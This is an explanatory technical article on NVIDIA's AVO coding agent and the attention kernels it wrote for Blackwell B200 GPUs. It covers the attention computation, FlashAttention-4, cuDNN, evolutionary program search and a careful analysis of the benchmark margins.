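# NVIDIA's AVO agent and its attention kernels for Blackwell GPUs

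## Attention kernels and the two expert implementations to beat

Agentic Variation Operators (AVO) is an NVIDIA method in which an AI coding agent repeatedly rewrites a program, tests each attempt, and keeps the correct versions that run at least as fast as the best one so far. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) announced the first results in *AVO* on 26 March. The agent had worked for seven days, without human help, on attention, the central operation of large language models. Its programs for NVIDIA's B200 chip ran up to 3.5% faster than cuDNN, the company's own library, and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 (FA4), the newest open-source implementation. A much longer second version of the paper, dated 25 November 2026, repeats both figures and names the language model behind the agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This version also adds experiments that remove parts of the agent, comparisons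 with rival search systems, several other kinds of program, and tests on 80 input shapes for each of the two main kinds of attention.

A gain of a few percent is more significant for attention than for an ordinary program, because engineers have tuned attention more aggressively than almost any other code of its kind. Chen and colleagues say that cuDNN and FA4 each took months of manual work on this generation of chips. The possible sources of a further 3.5% gain depend on what these programs compute and which parts of the chip sit idle while they run.

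### What attention computes

A kernel is a program that runs on a graphics processing unit (GPU) and carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Running a language model means launching a long series of kernels. The attention kernel handles the step in which each token (a word or part of a word) takes a weighted average of information from other tokens.

The model first gives each token three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Stacking the vectors of N tokens row by row yields three matrices Q, K and V, each with N rows and d columns. The number d is the head dimension, 128 in AVO's main experiments. The output is

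O = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Each entry of QKᵀ is the score for a pair of tokens, computed as the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the dimension of the vectors. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, so that each row becomes a set of positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by V averages the value vectors using those weights.

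A model computes attention many times in parallel, in separate "heads". In multi-head attention (MHA), every query head has its own keys and values, while in grouped-query attention (GQA), several query heads share one set. Attention can be causal, where a token may attend only to itself and earlier tokens, or non-causal, where it may attend to every token. Text generators use the causal form, which leaves about half of the score matrix empty.

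The size of that matrix makes a naive program slow. The program computes all N×N scores, writes them to the GPU's main memory, reads them back for the softmax, writes the weights, and reads those back for the last multiplication. At 32,768 tokens, the longest sequence in AVO's main benchmark, one head has about 1.07 billion scores. At two bytes per score, they take up 2.1 gigabytes, while Q, K and V take up 8.4 megabytes each. Main memory is outside the processor chip and is slow compared with the chip's arithmetic, so most of the running time goes into moving scores and weights that are only intermediate results.

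FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids the round trips. It cuts the matrices into tiles small enough for the fast on-chip memory, and does the scoring, softmax and averaging for one tile before fetching the next. A single kernel does all of this without ever building the full score matrix, and its result matches the naive program's up to rounding. In a blog post, NVIDIA reports that FlashAttention runs 7.6 times as fast as a standard PyTorch baseline and uses one twentieth of the memory, and that memory use grows in proportion to N rather than N².

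### Softmax one block at a time

The softmax complicates tiling because it needs the total of a whole row before any weight in that row is final. It also needs the row's largest score. Since e¹⁰⁰ already exceeds what a 32-bit floating-point number can hold, programs subtract the row's maximum from every score before exponentiating. This divides every term and the total by the same factor, so the weights do not change. But a kernel that processes the keys in blocks cannot determine the row's maximum until it reaches the last block.

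Online softmax solves this by keeping provisional values and correcting them. For each query, the kernel keeps a running maximum m, a running total ℓ and a partial output O. Suppose the first block holds two keys with scores 2 and 1, and the second block holds two keys with scores 4 and 3. After the first block, the maximum is 2 and the terms are e^(2−2) = 1 and e^(1−2) ≈ 0.368, so the total is 1.368 and the partial output is 1·v₁ + 0.368·v₂.

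In the second block, the maximum rises to 4. The old total and partial output were computed relative to 2, so the kernel multiplies both by e^(2−4) ≈ 0.135 to put them on the new scale. It then adds the new terms, e^(4−4) = 1 and e^(3−4) ≈ 0.368, to the total, which becomes 0.135 × 1.368 + 1.368 ≈ 1.553. At the end, the kernel divides the output by this total, which gives the four value vectors weights of 0.087, 0.032, 0.644 and 0.237, the same weights as an ordinary softmax over all four scores.

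Multiplying the partial output by the correction factor is called rescaling. In general, when block j arrives with scores S_j and values V_j, the kernel works out in turn the new maximum, the correction factor c, the new terms P, the new total and the new partial output:

m_new = max(m_old, largest entry of S_j)

c = e^(m_old − m_new)

P = e^(S_j − m_new)

ℓ_new = c · ℓ_old + sum of P

O_new = c · O_old + P · V_j

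If the scores in the second block had been 1 and 0, the maximum would have stayed at 2, and multiplying by the factor e⁰ = 1 would have changed nothing. This happens often, because a maximum that is already high seldom rises again. The wasted work is considerable, since a kernel that handles 128 queries at a time keeps a partial output of 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, and a sequence of 32,768 tokens contains 256 blocks of 128 keys. How the kernel treats blocks where the factor is 1 matters a good deal, both in FA4 and in the code that the AVO agent wrote.

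### The parts of a Blackwell GPU

The B200 belongs to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, the successor to Hopper, whose best-known chip is the H100. It has 148 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each a small processor with its own memory and arithmetic units. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) lists the speeds of the units that matter for attention. In each SM, the tensor cores, which only multiply matrices, perform 8,192 operations per clock cycle, while the exponential units, which softmax depends on, perform 16. The general-purpose units, which handle ordinary additions and multiplications, are slower than the tensor cores but faster than the exponential units.

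An SM runs its threads in warps, groups of 32 that execute the same instruction together. When an "if" statement sends some threads of a warp down one path and the rest down another, the warp has to run both paths in turn. Programmers call this divergence and try to avoid it in any loop that runs often.

Each thread keeps its working values in registers, the fastest storage on the chip. A thread can have at most 256 registers, and all the warps on an SM share a fixed number, so giving more to one warp leaves fewer for the others. A thread that runs out "spills" values to slower memory, and fetching them back takes time. Warps on the same SM can exchange data through its shared memory. Blackwell adds 256 kilobytes of tensor memory per SM, and the tensor cores write their results directly to it, whereas on Hopper those results took up registers.

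If one warp writes a result to memory and then signals that it is ready, a second warp must not see the signal before the result has arrived. A memory fence is the instruction that enforces this order. Some fences make the warp stop until its earlier memory operations are complete. Lighter ones only keep the operations in order and let the warp continue, but they are safe only where the programmer can rule out certain timings.

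### Dividing the work among warps

In early attention kernels, every warp did every step. FA4, like FlashAttention-3, uses warp specialization, which gives each group of warps one job for the whole run. The groups pass intermediate results to one another. FA4 runs 16 warps on an SM. Eight compute the softmax, four correct the partial output, and the last four share the loading, the matrix multiplications and the storing of final results.

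For each block of keys, a load warp starts the transfer of keys and values from main memory to shared memory, and a hardware copying unit completes it independently. A matrix-multiply warp then launches QKᵀ on the tensor cores, which write the scores to tensor memory. The softmax warps read the scores, with one thread per row of 128, so each thread can find its row's maximum without exchanging data with other threads. They exponentiate the scores, convert the resulting weights to a 16-bit format called BF16, and write them back. As soon as three quarters of the weights are in place, the matrix-multiply warp starts multiplying the weights by V and adding the result to the partial output.

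The correction warps rescale the partial output. On Hopper, the softmax warps also did this, which delayed them. On Blackwell, the partial output is in tensor memory, which any group of warps can access, so Zadouri and colleagues could give the rescaling to a separate group that runs while the softmax warps process their next scores.

FA4 also processes two tiles of 128 queries at once, with four softmax warps for each. While the tensor cores multiply matrices for the first tile, the softmax warps work on the second, and then they swap. A synchronization step stops the two softmax groups from computing exponentials at the same moment, since they would compete for the same few units. Signals called barriers control every hand-off between groups, and a group that reaches a barrier early has to wait. Much of the skill in writing such a kernel is in finding and removing these waits.

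### FlashAttention-4

FA4 is the fourth in a line of kernels that began in 2022. Its authors come from Princeton, Meta, Colfax Research, NVIDIA, Georgia Tech and Together AI. The paper appeared on 5 March 2026, three weeks before AVO, but the code had already been public for about eight months.

Its design responds to an uneven change in the hardware. From the H100 to the B200, NVIDIA raised the peak speed of the tensor cores from 1 to 2.25 quadrillion operations per second but left the exponential units and the shared memory of each SM as fast as before. Zadouri and colleagues calculated the effect for 128 queries against 128 keys with a head dimension of 128. The two matrix multiplications need 4 × 128³ ≈ 8.4 million operations, which take 1,024 cycles at 8,192 per cycle. The softmax needs 128² = 16,384 exponentials, which also take 1,024 cycles at 16 per cycle. Hopper's tensor cores had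 half the speed per SM, so the same multiplications took 2,048 cycles and the exponentials could finish while they ran. On Blackwell this requires perfect overlap, and any delay in the softmax leaves the tensor cores idle.

The introduction to the FA4 paper gives a larger imbalance, with exponentials and shared-memory traffic taking 25–60% longer than matrix multiplication. NVIDIA repeats this range for the exponentials alone. The paper's own cycle counts for the forward pass (the computation of the output) do not support it, since exponentials and multiplications take the same number of cycles and shared-memory traffic takes only 768. In the backward pass, which computes gradients during training, shared-memory traffic clearly takes longer than multiplication, at 3,328 cycles compared with 2,560. AVO's attention kernels cover only the forward pass, so the forward-pass tie is the relevant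 comparison for them.

FA4's first remedy is to compute some of the exponentials without the exponential units. The hardware works in powers of two, so kernels convert eˣ into a power of two beforehand. Any such power splits into a whole part and a fraction. For example, 2^(−1.3) = 2^(−2) × 2^(0.7). The whole part costs almost nothing, because a floating-point number stores its power of two in a separate field and the program can simply add to it. For the fraction f the kernel uses a polynomial:

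2^f ≈ 1 + 0.6951 f + 0.2276 f² + 0.0771 f³

At f = 0.7 the polynomial gives 1.62454, and the true value is 1.62450. The general-purpose units, which would otherwise be idle some of the time, can evaluate the polynomial while the exponential units work on other entries.

The approximation's largest relative error is about 0.009%, roughly 600 times that of the hardware unit. This hardly matters because the kernel rounds the result to BF16, and that rounding alone can be off by 0.39%. Zadouri and colleagues found that, after rounding, the polynomial matches the hardware to within one unit in the last digit on 99% of inputs. They use it for only 10–25% of the entries in each row because it takes extra registers, which the softmax warps are already short of. A thread may need 128 registers for its row of scores and another 64 for the weights. Emulating every exponential could cause spills that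 cancel the gain.

The second remedy is conditional rescaling, in which FA4 skips the correction when the maximum has risen only a little or not at all. The threshold is 8 in powers of two, so the kernel rescales only when the correction factor would be smaller than 1/256. Otherwise it keeps the old maximum as its reference point. In the example above, the rise from 2 to 4 is about 2.9 in powers of two, so FA4 would leave the partial output alone. The terms of the second block would then be e^(4−2) ≈ 7.39 and e^(3−2) ≈ 2.72, the total would be 11.48, and the weight of the third value vector would be 7.39/11.48 ≈ 0.644, as before. The reference point cancels in the final division as long as the total and the output use the same one, so the threshold is needed only to keep the numbers from getting too large.

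Skipping the rescaling also adds some work, however. The 32 threads of a warp handle different rows, and some rows may need rescaling when others do not. To avoid divergence, FA4 rescales for the whole warp if any thread in it needs to. The warp therefore has to check all its threads and then branch for every block of keys. The agent's kernel had a branch of this kind at one stage, and removing it produced the largest gain that Chen and colleagues analyze.

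A third improvement in FA4 is to start the long pieces of work first in causal attention. A query near the end of a sequence attends to far more keys than one near the beginning, so some pieces take much longer than others. If the long ones start last, most of the chip sits idle while the final few finish. On an H200, a Hopper chip, this reordering alone made multi-head attention 4–8% faster.

Zadouri and colleagues report a peak of 1,613 TFLOPS (trillion arithmetic operations per second) for the finished kernel on a B200, about 71% of what the tensor cores could reach if they never paused. The accompanying blog post, also titled *FlashAttention-4*, gives the peak as 1,605. By convention, the operation count is 4 × N² × d per head, halved for causal attention. It excludes exponentials and rescalings, so a kernel that spends less time on them scores higher. Sixteen heads at 32,768 tokens count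 as 8.8 trillion operations without a causal mask. At the peak rate, these take about 5.5 milliseconds, so a 1% saving is about 55 microseconds per call.

FA4 ran 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a kernel written in Triton, a language for GPU code, and 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN 9.13.

### cuDNN

cuDNN is NVIDIA's library of ready-made kernels for deep learning. Software such as PyTorch can call it for standard operations, so that developers need not write their own GPU code. The attention kernel that AVO competed with is closed-source, although NVIDIA has also begun to ship some open-source attention kernels for Blackwell and Hopper with the library's programming interface, as it announced in the notes to NVIDIA's *v1.19.1 release*. Closed source has not stopped ideas from flowing in. Before Blackwell, NVIDIA described the attention in cuDNN 9 as an implementation of FlashAttention-2.

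The version number in FA4's comparison deserves attention, because cuDNN became considerably faster soon afterwards. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for versions 9.13 and 9.14, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the versions from 9.15 on, record these changes to forward attention:

| cuDNN version | Change |
|---|---|
| 9.13.0 | About 5% faster, from skipping the softmax correction when possible |
| 9.13.1 | 5–10% faster on Blackwell for several kinds of attention, partly through ideas from FA4 |
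| 9.15.0 | Further gains for 16-bit inputs; a rescaling threshold of 8 and emulated exponentials become the default |
| 9.17.0 | Further gains for 16-bit inputs on Blackwell, with no figure given |
| 9.18.0 | 5–10% faster on Blackwell, forward and backward, causal and non-causal |
| 9.19.1 | Bug fixes only; the version that AVO had to beat |

If the gains of 9.13.1 and 9.18.0 multiply, those two releases alone made cuDNN 10–21% faster, enough to erase most of FA4's lead over 9.13.0. In the *FlashAttention-4* blog post, the developers say that they worked with the cuDNN team to bring FA4's techniques into the library, and that the latest cuDNN performs about as well as FA4.

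AVO's 10.5% lead is over the published form of FA4, while its 3.5% lead is over cuDNN, which already contained FA4's main ideas and several months of further tuning by NVIDIA's engineers. The 3.5% lead is therefore the harder one to obtain. NVIDIA has since updated cuDNN to version 9.28.1, according to its *Release Notes*, but the second version of the AVO paper still gives 9.19.1 as its baseline.

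The three projects also have people in common. Timmy Liu of NVIDIA is an author of the AVO paper and the March FA4 paper, though the conference version of *FlashAttention-4* by Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues does not list him. Chen and colleagues and the FA4 developers both thank the cuDNN team for feedback and support. NVIDIA therefore owns cuDNN, contributed to FA4, and built the agent that beat both. These ties make a carelessly configured baseline less likely than in a comparison by outsiders, and Chen and colleagues did use FA4's own timing script. But NVIDIA also had a stake in the result, because it was measuring its own agent on its own hardware.

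## How the AVO agent searches for faster code

The agent that outran cuDNN and FA4 works within a scheme that computer scientists call evolutionary search. The search keeps a population of candidate programs, each with a score. In every round it makes a new candidate from the existing ones, scores it, and updates the population. Let P be the population, x a program and f(x) its score. In slightly simplified notation, Chen and colleagues write one round as

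x_new = Vary(P)

P_new = Update(P, (x_new, f(x_new)))

Update adds the new program and its score, and may drop weak programs to keep the population small. Vary, the variation operator, creates new candidates. In classical evolutionary search, it makes small random changes to one program (mutation) and combines parts of two programs (crossover). Random changes to program text usually produce code that does not compile. A language model can propose edits that would make sense to a programmer, so recent systems use one in place of random mutation.

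### The language model's part in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

In most of these systems, variation has two stages:

Vary(P) = Generate(Sample(P))

Sample picks one or more parent programs from the population, and Generate writes a new program based on them. The language model is used only in Generate. The surrounding software, called the controller, does the rest, as in Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve.

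Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. A person writes the scoring function and most of the program, and a language model rewrites a single function within it. The controller stores the programs in a database divided into separate groups, called islands. For each prompt, it chooses an island and draws two programs from it, favoring high scores and short code. It labels the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1, and ends the prompt with the header of version 2, which the model completes. The controller runs the resulting program and discards it if it takes too long or gives an invalid answer, so later prompts contain no information about the failure. Otherwise, the controller adds the program and its score to the database.

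The controller also periodically empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each one with a copy of a top program from a surviving island. Between resets, the islands develop separately, which keeps the search from settling on one early success. FunSearch needed about a million samples from the model to produce its results, which included a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three in a line (a "cap set"), larger than any previously known.

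AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, can rewrite hundreds of lines of code, while FunSearch could rewrite only 10 to 20. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues give its main loop in six lines of code in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The controller samples a parent program and several others as inspiration, and builds a prompt from them. Only one of the six lines calls the model, which replies with a list of edits, each pairing a passage of the existing code with its replacement. The controller applies the edits, runs the tests, and stores the new program with its results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on AlphaEvolve, compares the loop to natural selection, in which the model produces mutations and the user's tests measure fitness.

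AlphaEvolve's database combines islands with an idea from MAP-Elites, an older algorithm that sorts candidates into categories and keeps the best in each. A program with mediocre overall performance can survive if it is the best of its type, and it may later supply an idea that the leading programs lack.

Chen and colleagues object that a model in this position produces one output per call and cannot consult a manual, test a change or revise its work before submitting it. They make the same objection to two newer systems. LoongFlow has the model plan, write and summarize, but always in that order. TTT-Discover retrains the model during the search, but still uses a fixed rule to choose which programs to develop further.

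The objection fits AlphaEvolve's basic loop, although the model does slightly more than the formula suggests. Users can let a model write part of the instructions for later prompts, or have it grade programs on qualities such as simplicity. The prompts also include the scores of earlier programs, but the model gets this feedback only in a later call, and only for the programs that the sampling rule picked. A model that has just written a promising kernel with one misplaced fence therefore has no opportunity to fix it.

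### What AVO changes

AVO replaces both stages with an agent, which is a language model in a loop with tools:

Vary(P) = Agent(P, K, f)

The first argument, P, is the lineage, which contains every version the agent has committed so far, with its scores. Each version is the source code of a kernel written in CUDA, NVIDIA's extension of C++ for programming GPUs. Some passages are in PTX, a language closer to the chip's own instructions. PTX lets programmers choose a particular kind of memory fence, for example.

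K is the knowledge base, a collection of reference material that the agent can search. It holds CUDA programming guides, the PTX manual, specifications of the Blackwell architecture, and existing kernels, including the source code of FA4. The agent could therefore read how FA4 does warp specialization and conditional rescaling instead of rediscovering them, so part of its achievement rests on that published work. FA4 is the only kernel that Chen and colleagues name, so it is unclear whether the agent could also read cuDNN's source, which is closed to outsiders but not to NVIDIA. The collection stays fixed during a run, so the agent cannot add its own findings to it, which Chen and colleagues count among AVO's limitations.

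The last argument, f, is the scoring function. It compares a kernel's output with that of a reference implementation and measures the kernel's speed in TFLOPS. The score is a list of numbers, one for each test configuration:

f(x) = (f₁(x), f₂(x), …, fₙ(x))

A kernel that gives wrong output scores zero, however fast it runs. Chen and colleagues tested multi-head attention in eight configurations, using four sequence lengths from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, each with and without the causal mask.

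Comparing two such lists requires combining each list's entries into one number. Chen and colleagues plot the agent's progress as a geometric mean, which for a full list is the eighth root of the product of its eight numbers. By this measure, a version that runs 2% faster on seven configurations and 5% slower on the eighth is about 1.1% faster overall. If any entry is zero, the mean is also zero.

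The agent takes over most of the decisions that AlphaEvolve leaves to its controller:

| Decision | AlphaEvolve | AVO |
|---|---|---|
| Which earlier versions to look at | Sampling rule | Agent |
| Which reference material to read | User, who puts it in the prompt | Agent, within the knowledge base |
| What code to write | Language model | Agent |
| When to run the tests | Controller, after each proposal | Agent, at any time |
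| Whether to repair a failed attempt | Controller, which goes on to the next sample | Agent |
| What to keep | Database rules | Commit rule |

### One variation step

A variation step in AVO is a working session that can last for hours, whereas a call to Generate in the older systems is a single reply from a model. During the seven-day run, the agent tried more than 500 ideas and committed 40 versions, one every four hours on average.

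The agent often begins by reading several earlier versions of the kernel and comparing their profiles, which measure where each version spends its time. A profile may show, for example, that one group of warps spends much of each cycle waiting at a barrier. The agent then looks up the relevant hardware limits in the manuals and decides on a change.

The agent edits the CUDA and PTX code, compiles it, and calls the scoring function. The first attempt often fails. The compiler may reject the code, the output may be wrong, or the kernel may be correct but slower than before, perhaps because the change requires more registers than the threads have. The agent reads the error message or the new profile, works out a cause, and edits again. It repeats this cycle until it has a version worth committing or drops the idea.

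Chen and colleagues save a new version only if it passes the correctness checks and scores at least as high on the benchmark as the best version so far. In an August blog post on AVO, NVIDIA (2026) lists "what to commit" among the agent's own decisions. The agent can choose when to submit a kernel, but the save rule prevents it from adding a slower one to the lineage.

The agent's priorities can shift over a run without anyone programming the change. Early steps may make structural changes modeled on the reference kernels, while later ones may make fine adjustments guided by profiles. In AlphaEvolve, by contrast, the controller handles every sample the same way unless a user changes its settings.

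### Memory and the supervisor

The lineage leaves out kernels that fail, but the agent's conversation history includes them, along with the edits, compiler messages, profiles and reasoning from the whole run. Over a week, this history grows far too long to fit in a language model's context. NVIDIA says AVO's persistent memory carries the material beyond a single context, so the agent can resume where it stopped instead of reconstructing the search.

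The successful versions are also in git, the standard tool programmers use to track changes to their code. Each commit holds one kernel and its score, so the agent can go back to any earlier version, compare it with the current one, or resume an approach it had abandoned.

Even with memory, the agent can get stuck. It may run out of ideas or keep making edits that fail to raise the score. In later 24-hour tests, Chen and colleagues saw this happen in three recurring ways. The agent fixed one compilation error only to expose another, alternated between fast kernels with wrong output and slow kernels with correct output, or made the kernel slower by using too many registers or doing less work in parallel.

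When AVO's supervisor detects one of these episodes, it reviews the whole course of the search and suggests several new directions. The main agent still chooses what to inspect, change and test. Chen and colleagues call the supervisor's role self-supervision because no human takes part. In their 24-hour tests, removing the supervisor reduced speed far more than removing the knowledge base did.

### The agent, its model and its predecessors

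The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.6, according to the second version of the AVO paper. The first version said only that "frontier LLMs" power it. NVIDIA built its own harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and feedback. The agent can edit files, run commands, move through directories and retrieve documentation. NVIDIA uses the same agent for ordinary software engineering, and Chen and colleagues added only the knowledge base and the scoring function for kernel work.

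The August blog post offers some evidence that the agent is general-purpose. NVIDIA ran it with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games with no stated rules or goals. The agent completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games. In the post's subtitle, NVIDIA contrasts this with a score of about 30% for the model alone, but it warns in the text that the two figures come from different setups and do not measure AVO's contribution. Another harness, VISTA, completed the same levels with the same model, though it needed 7,542 actions compared with AVO's 6,624. This shows that AVO can work outside programming, but it is weak evidence for the value of any particular part of AVO's design.

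Some of the same engineers had built simpler systems of this kind before. NVIDIA's February 2025 post *Automating GPU Kernel Generation with DeepSeek-R1 and Inference Time Scaling* describes the first, and is listed on the company's author pages for Terry Chen and Bing Xu, both leading authors on the AVO paper. An engineer wrote an initial prompt, and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, generated an attention kernel. A verifier on an H100 then analyzed the kernel and produced the next prompt. The model did not control this loop, since the verifier determined its feedback and the search ended after a fixed 15 minutes. The workflow produced correct kernels for 100% of the easiest problems on KernelBench, a Stanford benchmark, and for 96% of those on the next level. These percentages measure correctness, not speed.

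By January 2026, the engineers had also handed over the testing to agents. *VibeTensor* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a deep-learning library, similar in purpose to PyTorch, that coding agents wrote in about two months. Its core has about 63,500 lines of code. Humans set goals and priorities but did not review individual changes. The agents ran the tests and kept a change when the checks passed.

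VibeTensor came with a collection of AI-written kernels, including one for attention. On an H100, the attention kernel ran 1.54 times as fast as PyTorch's built-in attention in one training setup, but only 0.67 times as fast when processing prompts in small batches with grouped-query attention. Xu and colleagues also described a "Frankenstein" effect, in which parts that work correctly on their own combine into a slow whole. AVO's commit rule addresses this problem, which a correctness test alone would not prevent, by also requiring speed.

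### Evolution or hill climbing

AVO's main run followed a single line of versions, with no islands or competing families of programs. Each new version had to match or beat the best one before it. This is the rule of hill climbing, one of the simplest search methods, which repeatedly changes the current solution and keeps each change if the result is no worse.

In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) applied the simplest form of this rule to programs. They show a language model the best program so far, request 64 or 512 separate edits, and adopt the best edited program if it scores at least as high. They store no other programs. They call this method both hill climbing and "a simple evolutionary algorithm". Both names are defensible because textbooks on evolutionary computation include populations of one.

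The agent can still find designs that a plain hill climber cannot. Suppose a faster design requires three changes, and each of the first two slows the kernel. A hill climber accepts or rejects each edit separately, so it rejects the first change and never reaches the third. The AVO agent can make all three within one variation step, because the commit rule applies only to the kernel it finally submits. It also remembers what has failed, whereas Hill Sampling starts every round with only the current best program.

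Chen and colleagues describe another difference, which they call "lineage-internal semantic crossover". The agent can read several old kernels, take an idea from each, and write new code that combines them. The effect resembles crossover, but the agent combines techniques rather than pieces of text. Chen and colleagues note that all the parent kernels come from one trajectory. These kernels are likely to have more in common than programs from separate islands, and an early design choice that rules out a better kernel may affect them all. AVO is not guaranteed to find the best possible kernel, and in a single lineage the supervisor is the main protection against getting stuck on a merely good one.

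The researchers justify the label "evolution" by defining AVO as a variation operator, which does not depend on the structure of the population. An agent could fill the same role in a search with islands or an archive, but they chose a single lineage to isolate the operator's effect. The label is correct by definition, but a reader who hears that "evolution" produced the attention kernels will picture many candidates competing, which did not happen in the main run. That run is more accurately described as hill climbing by an agent with a long memory.

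The lack of a population is not necessarily a weakness. With a small open model and eight H100s, Beck and colleagues took under five hours to beat AlphaEvolve's published result on circle packing, the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. They also beat AlphaEvolve on a problem of Paul Erdős about overlapping functions, but fell short on a third problem, about sums and differences of sets. Adding archives or diversity rules did not help in their experiments.

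*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Each method had the same $20 budget on nine mathematical problems. One of the simple methods generates a batch of programs, then shows the model a random selection of those that ran, regardless of score. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary system, on six of the nine problems.

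The way people posed the problem did make a large difference. On one of the nine problems, where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to cover a wider class of functions, all three methods in their comparison reached 0.3482. Expert advice in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs with the advice and in one of three without it. For AVO, the corresponding choices are the tests, the tools and the knowledge base, which people supplied.

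These problems differ from kernel writing in ways that favor simple sampling. Beck and colleagues usually gave a program only a few seconds to run, which made thousands of independent attempts practical, while a competitive attention kernel takes long stretches of debugging. AVO's only direct evidence on kernels comes from a preliminary experiment, which favors larger populations. Eight lineages that exchanged their kernels every four hours found faster kernels than the best of eight isolated runs.

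## The seven-day run and its benchmark results

The seven-day run produced 40 versions of a multi-head attention kernel, and Chen and colleagues timed the final one against cuDNN and FA4. It beat both in all four causal tests. In the four non-causal tests, it was slightly faster than both on long sequences and matched them on short ones. The published leads of 3.5% over cuDNN and 10.5% over FA4 are the largest from any single test. Its lead over cuDNN averaged between 1% and 2% across all eight tests.

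### Test conditions

The tests cover the forward pass during prefill, when a model processes a whole prompt at once. They don't cover decode, when a model produces output one token at a time, or the backward pass used in training. Every test uses 16 heads, a head dimension of 128 and BF16 precision.

Chen and colleagues took the batch sizes from the FA4 paper, which fixes the total at 32,768 tokens, so shorter sequences come in larger batches. Attention's operation count grows with the square of the sequence length but only in proportion to the batch size. The longest setting therefore still involves eight times as much arithmetic as the shortest:

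| Sequence length | Sequences in the batch | Operations, non-causal | Operations, causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 8 | 1.1 trillion | 0.55 trillion |
| 8,192 | 4 | 2.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| 16,384 | 2 | 4.4 trillion | 2.2 trillion |
| 32,768 | 1 | 8.8 trillion | 4.4 trillion |

Zadouri and colleagues also tested sequences of 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. They found FA4 consistently faster than its competitors from about 4,000 tokens upward, so the AVO tests fall in the range where FA4 is strongest.

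The B200 machine ran CUDA 13.1 and PyTorch 2.10.0, the versions the FA4 developers list. The baselines were cuDNN 9.19.1 and FA4 at commit 71bf77c. Chen and colleagues name the commit because FA4 is an open project whose code keeps changing. With these details, anyone with a B200 can set up the same two baselines.

Chen and colleagues timed the kernels using FA4's script and the FA4 paper's settings. Each measurement starts with five warm-up passes that do not count, because the first passes include one-time work such as loading the program. The script then averages ten timed passes. The team repeated the experiment ten times, for a total of a hundred timed passes per kernel and setting.

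Fresh, repeated measurements of the final kernel guard against a common problem in automated search, where an agent tries hundreds of variants and sometimes keeps one that measured best only because of a lucky timing. The agent still had an advantage over the cuDNN and FA4 engineers. The same eight settings also served as the scoring function during the search, so the agent could tune the kernel to exactly these shapes, while the engineers were writing for a much wider range of inputs. Chen and colleagues later tried the kernel on 80 shapes, most of which had not been used in the search.

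### Results with and without the causal mask

Chen and colleagues made two comparisons. In the main one, they ran all three kernels themselves. In the other, they set their own measurements of the AVO kernel against the speeds printed in the FA4 paper. The table gives AVO's lead in throughput:

| Baseline and mask | Baselines run by Chen and colleagues | Baselines as printed in the FA4 paper |
|---|---|---|
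| cuDNN, causal | 0.4% to 3.5% | 3.6% to 7.5% |
| FA4, causal | 5.0% to 10.5% | 3.7% to 8.8% |
| cuDNN, non-causal | Within noise on short sequences, 1.8% to 2.4% on long ones | 1.4% to 3.4% |
| FA4, non-causal | Within noise on short sequences, modest gains on long ones | 2.3% to 3.9% |

In the main comparison, "long" apparently means 16,384 and 32,768 tokens. Chen and colleagues write "larger than 16384", but they give a range of gains, and only one of the four lengths is larger than 16,384.

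Both headline figures come from the causal tests. The "up to 10.5%" figure comes from one of eight settings, in which the AVO kernel did 10.5% more arithmetic per second than FA4 and so took 9.5% less time for the same work. In two of the other settings, both non-causal, Chen and colleagues could not distinguish the two kernels' speeds.

The four causal leads over cuDNN range from 0.4% to 3.5%, so their average is between 1.2% and 2.7%. If the two short non-causal settings are counted as ties, the average lead over all eight settings is between 1.1% and 1.9%. The causal lead over FA4 averages between 6.4% and 9.1%.

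cuDNN already had a large part of the AVO kernel's lead over FA4. In every causal setting, the AVO kernel was at least 5.0% faster than FA4 but at most 3.5% faster than cuDNN, so cuDNN must also have been faster than FA4. In the setting where the AVO kernel beat FA4 by 10.5%, cuDNN beat it by at least 6.8% (1.105/1.035 ≈ 1.068). Human engineers at NVIDIA had therefore already found most of that improvement, although the agent may have reached it in a different way.

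The smallest causal lead, 0.4%, is close to a tie. On the longest causal setting, a lead of that size would save about 10 microseconds in a pass of at least 2.6 milliseconds. The evidence that AVO beats cuDNN on causal attention is stronger for the settings with the largest leads.

### Why the second comparison gives different margins

Chen and colleagues added the second comparison because speeds vary from machine to machine with factors such as driver version, temperature and clock frequency. The B200's nominal peak assumes a clock frequency of 1,850 MHz, and a chip that runs 1% slower loses roughly 1% of its throughput, which is more than twice the smallest lead over cuDNN on causal attention.

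A difference in overall machine speed cannot explain the whole shift, though, because it would move both baselines in the same direction, and in the causal tests they moved in opposite directions. AVO's smallest lead over the printed cuDNN speeds is 3.6%, larger than its biggest lead in the main comparison, so the FA4 developers must have measured cuDNN as slower than Chen and colleagues did in all four causal settings. They measured FA4 as faster in at least some settings. For example, AVO's 10.5% lead over FA4 shrank to 8.8% or less.

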